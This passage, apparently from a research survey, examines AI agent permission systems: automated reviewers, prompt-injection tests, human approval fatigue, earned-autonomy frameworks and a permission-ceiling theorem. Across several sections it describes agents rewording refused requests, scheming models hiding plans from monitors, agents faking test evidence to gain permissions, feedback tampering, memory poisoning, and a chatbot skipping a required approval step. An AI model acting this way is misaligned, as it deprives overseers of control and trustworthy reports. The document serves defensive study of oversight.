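A reviewer that blocks an action once will probably block a similar one, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure should be lower. Both companies still limit how many times an agent can be refused. Auto mode stops approving actions after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and asks the user instead. OpenAI ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The limits of 20 and ten catch an agent whose blocked attempts are spread among approved ones.

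Auto mode's limit on repeated refusals has become weaker when nobody is there to answer. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached this limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The classifier must still approve later actions, but repeated refusals no longer bring in a person or stop the agent.

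A detailed explanation of a refusal helps the agent find a safer approach, but it could also help the agent reword the same request. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent gets only the name of the rule it broke. OpenAI gives Codex the reviewer's rationale and tells it not to use a workaround to get the same result. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

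OpenAI lets users approve one retry of a specific action that Auto-review has denied, but the retry goes through review again. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Comparing Auto-review and auto mode

In the sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Auto-review considered 720 requests and approved 713. This shows that it rarely interrupts work, but is little evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would have approved all 720. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on mostly synthetic cases. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they added attacks that deleted or altered data. They say that Auto-review mostly allowed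 these attacks because the attacks weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which caught 83% of overeager actions. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases, while OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic ones and gives no sample size.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from another company, Trajectory Labs, which tested both products in July 2026. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. Anthropic reports these results:

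| Agent | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Three Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

This test shows very little about auto mode's classifier, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The difference between the products mainly reflects the agents' own resistance. The results are more informative about Codex, where attacks succeeded about 69% less often with Auto-review than with full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, so some of that reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer.

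The attacks had been optimized against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that wasn't in the comparison. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and didn't test the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic says the new version could change them.

Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Rehberger demonstrated an attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, as *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the zero in the comparison doesn't apply to every attack.

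Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also say Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

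Auto mode can block a scheming model's action if the action breaks a rule, but it would miss a plan whose actions each look harmless. Anthropic says that catching such a plan would require a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and even that would work only if the reasoning revealed the plan.

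## Can human approval serve as the outside check?

When an automatic reviewer can't settle a request, systems usually ask the user. Progent can send permission expansions to a human approver, and Zhang and Zhang accept as evidence a person's fresh signature, which an agent's session can't produce itself. A well-designed approval prompt prevents the agent from approving its own request, but the agent can still influence the person who decides.

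### Why designs end with a person

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. All relied on people for some security decisions, and 15 prompted them for approval while the agent worked.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model often lacks the information to decide alone. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said which files it may change, and no model can reliably infer a limit the user never mentioned. If the user answers directly, the model doesn't have to guess.

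They also point out that none of the 21 systems let a model alone judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That evidence is weaker now, because Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code four months later. The argument about missing information still holds, but it only shows that the authority to expand permissions has to come from the user, not that the user will notice a dangerous command.

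### How the agent affects the approver

The agent's choice of actions determines how many permission requests the user sees. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

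The timing of a request also affects how carefully the user reviews it. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. The agent asks whenever it needs something, so a request may arrive when the user is busy even if the agent didn't time it deliberately.

Users can also pay less attention to an agent once it has worked reliably several times, as 31.8% said they did in the survey. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to a problem Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are to step in when something goes wrong.

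The agent may also write the approval request. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can sound confident without being competent, and that it can change a person's decision by choosing which facts to disclose, even if every fact it states is true.

Showing the user the exact command doesn't make approval a fully reliable check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

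### The study of 1,053 testers

People may overstate how carefully they review permission prompts, so Anthropic tested this directly and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

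The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so they added little as a second check.

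Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely explanation. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If those who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, that would explain some of the drop.

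The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing bad could happen. A developer with a live database might check commands more carefully. But knowing about the evaluation could also have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and published the results in the article announcing that product as the new default. These limitations make 13.6% a poor estimate for everyday work, but they probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

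Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, so the permission mode may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

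### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click through without thinking, but the figure alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless and wanted.

The rejected plans show that users do push back on some things, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but they would have little reason to reject a request to run the project's tests. Neither rate measures how many rejections were about safety or how many dangerous proposals users approved.

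The contrast fits a suggestion from Mitchell and colleagues that agents should finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole. Reviewing a plan in advance is riskier because the agent may not follow it. The plan limits the agent only if something outside the agent checks later tool calls against the plan.

Asking less often could also help the reviewer stay alert. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

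$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can handle before tiring. If $C$ is 25, reliability falls to one half by the 50th review. In that simulation, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through.

Turan assumed a rate at which the reviewer tires and gave the reviewer perfect judgement at the start, so the percentages don't describe real people. The general result is still useful. Once the harm from tiring the reviewer outweighs the benefit of extra prompts, asking for more approvals makes the system less safe.

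### Showing consequences instead of commands

Some requests look harmless unless the user knows what came before. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both fine, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the problem.

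Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested prompts that address this. A monitor records what the agent does and where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's own account. The prompt then repeats the user's original restriction and states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains data from the raw rows. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt:

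| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence appeared to improve on the full log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. That prompt also took twice as long as the shortest one, so it would be hard to use for dozens of requests a day.

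### Letting users write the rules in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task.

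One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked |
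|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection, mainly because they rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even so, participants reported feeling in control under all three methods.

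In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Referring a suspicious action to a person is therefore a much weaker safeguard than blocking it.

The experiment can't show why people who wrote rules approved more, partly because they saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask". They also blocked less overreach overall than either of the other groups, but only the difference from the group that approved each action was statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants had no real money or data at risk.

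Also, not every approval was clearly a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some users might be glad it did. In ordinary use, the user's approval would authorize the call. But just by suggesting the call, the agent would have changed what the user authorized. That may be harmless for a phone call, but less so for reading private messages.

### Predicting what the user would choose

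Another way to reduce prompts is to predict the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. They then trained a system to predict these choices from each person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

The system was right 85.1% of the time. When it predicted only the decisions it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters. With no history of the user's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a few earlier answers from the user raised it to 77.7%.

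Participants chose to share in about 69% of the decisions in the test data, so a system that always predicted "share" would have been more accurate than the system with no history, even though it would have handed over everything people wanted to keep private. The data included only choices marked "always" or "never", so it left out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. Even with full history, the system wrongly predicted "share" for 15.2% of the data that users had refused to share.

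A correctly predicted choice can still be a bad one. Nearly all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once. The assistant sometimes presented unnecessary data as if the task required it, and participants shared it 78.2% of the time when they believed it was necessary and about 38% of the time when they judged it unnecessary. An agent that overstates its needs could therefore get the user's approval and also teach the system to approve similar requests.

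### Learning from hurried approvals

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how little a single approval may reveal. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If ordinary users approve about 97% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p(\text{approved} \mid \text{dangerous})}{p(\text{approved} \mid \text{harmless})} \approx \frac{0.864}{0.97} \approx 0.89$$

An approval then cuts the odds that a command is dangerous by only 11%. After 50 prompts, it cuts them by about 2%. Ten approvals at that stage would cut the odds by less than a fifth, even if each were an independent judgement. The calculation combines data from paid testers and ordinary users, so it is only an illustration, but ten quick approvals are far too little evidence for a system to treat as a settled preference.

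Salerno and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their interviews. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. If the system turns those approvals into a rule, the user also no longer sees the later prompts that might have revealed the mistake.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

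Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk if developers train agents on approvals. Tired users tend to accept fluent explanations, so training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries would make careful review less likely and produce more hurried approvals to train on. They argue that this could happen but don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

They propose testing whether approvals mean anything by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the reviewer catches them. A missed error could trigger a break or a change of reviewer. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. They also recommend a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval, which is difficult for a developer who works alone and just wants the test fixed.

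### Taking a permission back

If approvals are often careless, users need to be able to undo them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help during a long task. Another two systems update their policies from the user's choices during a task but give the user no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

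Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were generally better at letting users change permissions, with exceptions. The researchers found no way to revoke access to a folder within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them.

They found another problem in the Claude chatbot, which offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt.

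A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of how the product works, but the log records that the action skipped the approval step. Although the inference may have been reasonable and an unsent draft does little harm, the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to show an approval prompt. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the automatic approvals except by blocking the tool.

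## Should a good record earn an agent wider permissions?

When an agent has worked well for weeks, its user has reason to stop checking every request. Several proposals make this a rule, under which an agent starts with few permissions and gains more as its record improves. The agent then influences its permissions through all of its work, not only through the requests it makes.

### The case for earned autonomy

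Employers rarely let a new employee make large payments alone. They watch the person's work first and give the person more authority as they see evidence of reliability. Supporters of earned autonomy want to treat agents the same way. Fixed permissions have to be narrow enough for an untested agent, so they keep blocking useful work long after the agent has shown it can do that work reliably.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) adopts the comparison openly and names its levels after jobs. An agent starts as an Intern, which can only read data and report on it. To rise further, it must meet these requirements, among others:

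| Promotion to | What the agent may then do | Minimum time at the previous level | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Recommend actions and carry them out once a person approves | 2 weeks | None |
| Senior | Carry out approved types of action and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Over 95% |
| Principal | Work on its own within an approved domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% |

Each promotion also requires a security check, evidence of business value, a record with no critical incidents, and sign-off from the people responsible for the agent. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

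The Alliance gives the example of a healthcare IT team that adopted the framework after an automated workflow with too many privileges nearly caused an incident. The team's new agent spent two weeks with read-only access, then began proposing fixes for people to approve. They approved more than 95% of its proposals without changes.

An agent's acceptance rate depends on its reviewers as well as its work, because a reviewer who approved everything would give any agent a perfect record. The framework counts this rate towards promotion to Senior, so hurried approvals could help an agent reach the level where it no longer needs approval in advance.

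Other proposals limit the permissions an agent can earn with a good record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents with good reputation scores earn standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but adjust permissions to the current risk in areas such as healthcare. *Soei* (2026) would grant coding agents a level of autonomy for each class of task, and automatically demote them if their results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing. Its developers accept that "autonomy must follow evidence" but don't think they have enough evidence yet, and its agents still need approval for every workflow they submit.

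### How users extend trust in practice

Many users give an agent more autonomy without following any framework. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

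Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, so the figures don't show that they were watching for unauthorized actions. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

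An agent's good record may partly reflect its user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Permissions that an agent earned while working for an expert might not be justified when a less experienced colleague takes over.

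Users also tend to check an agent's code more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A developer could therefore have good reason to trust the agent's code but little evidence about how it uses a shell or handles passwords.

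Developers in the survey also described what would make them grant more autonomy. Reliability mattered, but in more than half of the responses they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These developers wanted limits that would still help if their trust turned out to be misplaced.

### What a record can't show

Zhang and Zhang object to earned autonomy when an agent's record can raise the limit on what it may ever do. The agent often produces that record itself, and even an accurate record may not show whether wider permissions are safe, since an agent can write excellent code and still obey a hostile instruction in a web page. Zhang and Zhang also point out that package managers can run installation scripts, so permission to install packages may let a stranger's code run, however well the agent programs.

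Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without an incident. If a failure rate of 0.3% applied independently to each task, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

The true rate on similar tasks is therefore probably lower than that. But if none of the 1,000 tasks contained hostile text, an agent that obeys every hostile instruction it reads could have produced the same record. So could a scheming agent that was waiting for wider permissions.

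Testing an agent against deliberate attacks would give better evidence. The Alliance's framework requires this adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. A Senior agent must have passed a penetration test, but it may act without prior approval even if it has never undergone adversarial testing.

Evidence can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. Shajari argues that an agent's skill at analysis doesn't show that it can safely act on that analysis, and that results from a sandbox apply only to that sandbox. A trading agent that makes good forecasts with simulated money hasn't shown that it can manage a real account.

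### A ceiling that no record can raise

Zhang and Zhang don't reject earned autonomy. In their model, a good record can widen the permissions an agent has now, but only up to a limit that the user fixes in advance. The model describes permissions as sets of effects, such as changing a file in a particular folder. A grant fixes three things:

- The ceiling $B$ contains every effect the grant could ever allow.
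- The initial active authority $P_0$ contains the effects allowed at the start, all of which must be in $B$.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant can survive, such as a new plan or a new tool.

The active authority can change as the agent works. Narrowing it needs no evidence, but any other change must meet the evidence conditions in the grant, even if it removes more effects than it adds. In both cases, the monitor then removes anything in the proposed authority $P_t^{\mathrm{prop}}$ that falls outside the ceiling $B$, so the active authority becomes $P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$.

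Progent's monotonic confinement is stricter, because permissions can only shrink between approvals. Here they can also grow automatically during the session, but only a new grant from the user can raise $B$.

The transition envelope deals with a different problem. A user approves an agent with a particular model, memory and set of tools for a particular task, and any of these may change while the grant is in force. Zhang and Zhang identify six kinds of change that matter, some of which overlap:

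| Kind of change | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A different model or a new saved instruction | Something else now determines the agent's choices |
| Capability | A new tool, or a new version of an old one | The agent may be able to cause new effects |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | The user never evaluated the agent now acting |
| Task or phase | A move from testing to deployment | The next actions may be harder to undo |
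| Trust context | Text from a web page saved as a lasting rule | An outsider may now influence the agent |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval policy | The grant may have relied on the old safeguards |

If the monitor detects a change that isn't in the envelope, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if every active permission is still below the ceiling. For example, a company might allow a model from one provider, but not another, to edit its code. Switching to the second provider would suspend the grant, even though the list of permitted effects would stay the same.

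### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its effects beyond what users have granted. Before the agent carries out an action $a$, the monitor works out the effects that the action requests, $\mathrm{Req}(a)$. The action's real effects, $\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a)$, also depend on $S_t$, the state of the agent and its surroundings at the time. The theorem makes four assumptions:

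1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. An action's real effects never go beyond the effects it requests.
3. All active permissions, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, lie within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The agent can't control the monitor.

It follows that every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling issued by a user.

The proof takes any action that the monitor allows under a grant. By the second assumption, the action's real effects are among those it requests. The monitor allows the action only if all the requested effects are in $P_t$, and everything in $P_t$ is also in $B$. Together, these facts give

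$$\mathrm{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The first assumption extends this result to every protected effect, because none can occur without passing through the monitor. The third covers actions by sub-agents, and the fourth ensures that the agent can't disable or alter the checks.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's record. Even if the agent forged all the evidence, its permissions could rise only to $B$, with every permitted effect active. A designer can therefore use imperfect evidence, such as test results, to decide how many of those effects should be active.

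Two of the assumptions repeat Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The assumption about real effects is harder to meet. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent may edit code and run tests but has no network tool. The surrounding software then adds a network service but does not update the monitor. The agent runs the tests in a way that sends their output to the new service. The monitor detects only a request to run local tests and allows it, so data leaves the computer. The monitor applies its rule correctly but to outdated information, and this can happen any number of times.

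### What a passing test can change

Take the coding agent that needs a missing package, and suppose its ceiling contains four effects:

$$B = \{\text{edit},\ \text{test},\ \text{download},\ \text{push}\}$$

The envelope allows the agent to edit project files, run tests, download packages from one registry and push code to a branch for review. At first, only editing and testing are active. Under the grant's two evidence rules, passing the local tests activates downloads, and passing a larger set of tests, which needs the downloaded packages, activates pushing.

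| Event | Proposed permissions | Active permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts | edit, test | edit, test |
| Local tests pass | edit, test, download | edit, test, download |
| Larger tests pass | edit, test, download, push, deploy | edit, test, download, push |

If the agent wrote both sets of tests, it could make them pass without doing the work properly and so activate all four effects. It still couldn't deploy the code to customers, because deployment isn't in the ceiling and no test result can add it.

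The user should therefore grant this ceiling only if all four effects would be acceptable from an agent that cheats. Starting with two active permissions may still reduce accidents, because an honest agent doesn't get the others until it has some evidence that its code works. It also leaves a record of when each permission became active. But it gives no additional guarantee against an agent that fakes the evidence.

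Suppose the user changes the last rule, so that pushing requires the developer's fresh signature. Zhang and Zhang's method for calculating the new limit starts with the initial permissions and adds anything the agent could unlock using evidence it can produce with them. It then repeats this with the larger set until nothing new appears. Under the original rules, the calculation adds downloads and then pushing. Under the new rule, it stops at

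$$\{\text{edit},\ \text{test},\ \text{download}\}$$

The agent can't push anything until the developer signs. This works only if there is no way to get that permission without the signature. If a long record without errors could also earn it, the agent could gain the ability to push without the developer's approval.

### Evidence from outside the session

Several kinds of evidence besides a fresh signature can support a limit below the ceiling. An outside evaluator could run tests that the agent can't edit or run. Another system could provide an attestation, a signed statement about something it has checked, such as which software produced a file. *Soei* requires such attestations at its highest level, where an agent can deploy code unattended. Even a waiting period can help, because an agent can't make time pass faster.

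However, an agent may still be able to influence evidence that it can't produce. An outside evaluator who reruns the agent's own tests adds little. A developer's signature is hard to forge, but people often approve dangerous requests, so an agent might get a signature just by asking. Under Zhang and Zhang's theorem, the limit then holds only until the developer signs, whether or not the developer read the request. They acknowledge that it is an open question how independent such evidence is in practice.

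The Alliance's framework includes some outside evidence, since people must approve each promotion. Whether it also has a fixed ceiling depends on how an organization uses it. A Principal agent works within an approved domain, which can serve as a ceiling if the agent's record can't widen it. Zhang and Zhang argue that if a good record can eventually remove the last limit, the system guarantees only that the agent will stay within the highest level it could reach through its own conduct, even if its current level is lower.

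Researchers have also tried to remove an agent's incentive to corrupt the evidence about its work. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that learn from feedback they can tamper with. In ordinary training, an action that inflates the feedback is reinforced by the inflated score. Under decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently at each step, carries out one and has a supervisor rate the other, so tampering no longer favours the action that caused it. In a simulated 3D world, ordinary agents tampered in 78% of episodes. Agents trained on a supervisor's approval tampered in 18%, and decoupling cut this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent trained with secure feedback. The proof behind the method assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider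 unrealistic in many settings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rewarded each step for how useful an overseer expected it to be, not for its later results. When a language model wrote the tests for its own code, ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and MONA avoided this. An agent trained with MONA can still benefit from misleading the overseer about a single step, and the method also depends on the overseer's quality. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced a perfect overseer with a learned one in small trials and found no cheating in the best run, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original results.

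### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that an agent stays within its permission ceiling, but not that it does what the user wanted. If the ceiling allows the agent to edit project files, the agent can delete the wrong one without violating the guarantee. The full model can include a separate check that an action fits the user's goal, but Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that building a reliable one is an unsolved problem.

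The guarantee's value also depends on where the user sets the ceiling. A user who sets it too high gets little protection, and one who sets it too low has to keep issuing new grants. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing it. The coding agent's user might not know at the start that the task will need a particular registry, which is the difficulty that led designers to adaptive permissions.

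Effects that are each permitted can also be harmful together, as when an agent reads a secret and then reveals it in a permitted message. So can changes to the agent. The envelope might allow the agent to add a software package and edit a configuration file, which together might open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main open problem in their model.

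Zhang and Zhang prove a theorem but have no data from working systems. They propose measuring how often a grant stays in force after a change that should have ended it, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to authorize the agent again. Shajari, writing in November 2026, also leaves an experiment to future work, in which independently recorded sandbox results would gradually widen an agent's authority below a fixed ceiling. The argument for this form of earned autonomy is good, but there is little evidence of how well it works or how much it would interrupt people.

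### Permission drift in agents that remember

An agent that runs for months can accumulate permissions even if every expansion was reasonable at the time. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a test the agent passed in March still counts in June, and nothing forces the active permissions to shrink, so they are likely to rise to the ceiling and stay there.

A user's saved approval can similarly outlast the task that justified it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

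Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used within a certain number of steps or since the task entered a new phase. This reduces the harm from an accident, but it doesn't lower the limit on what a cheating agent can get permission to do, because the agent could regain a removed permission by producing the same evidence again. It could also keep a permission active by using it unnecessarily. Requiring new outside evidence each time would be safer for dangerous permissions.

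*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that automatically moves a running agent to lower or higher levels of authority as its condition changes. Under such a policy, the agent's authority can depend on its history as well as its current condition, so an auditor who examined only its current condition might be unable to tell why it had a particular permission.

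Memory makes drift harder to notice because it can change an agent's behaviour while its permissions stay the same. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a saved preference can set the details of a later tool call, and how a stored credential can keep working after the user meant it to lapse. A hostile instruction that enters the agent's memory during one task may take effect much later, when the page it came from is gone. As with the drifting templates in face recognition, the owner may notice nothing unusual.

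Suppose the coding agent reads on a web page that a certain download site is safe, and saves this as a rule. Months later, it uses the rule to justify a request for network access. A controller that trusts the agent's memory would then be relying on a stranger's claim. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, saving the rule would count as a change to the agent's control state and trust context, and the monitor could suspend the grant. But the monitor has to detect the change, so it can't ignore memory. If it suspended the grant whenever anything in memory changed, though, a learning agent would be almost unusable.

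Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents of this kind and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, correcting or removing it. Deleting the web page's claim from memory may not be enough if the agent has already copied it into a summary or a reusable procedure. To undo the damage, someone would need a record of where each rule came from and which permissions depended on it.
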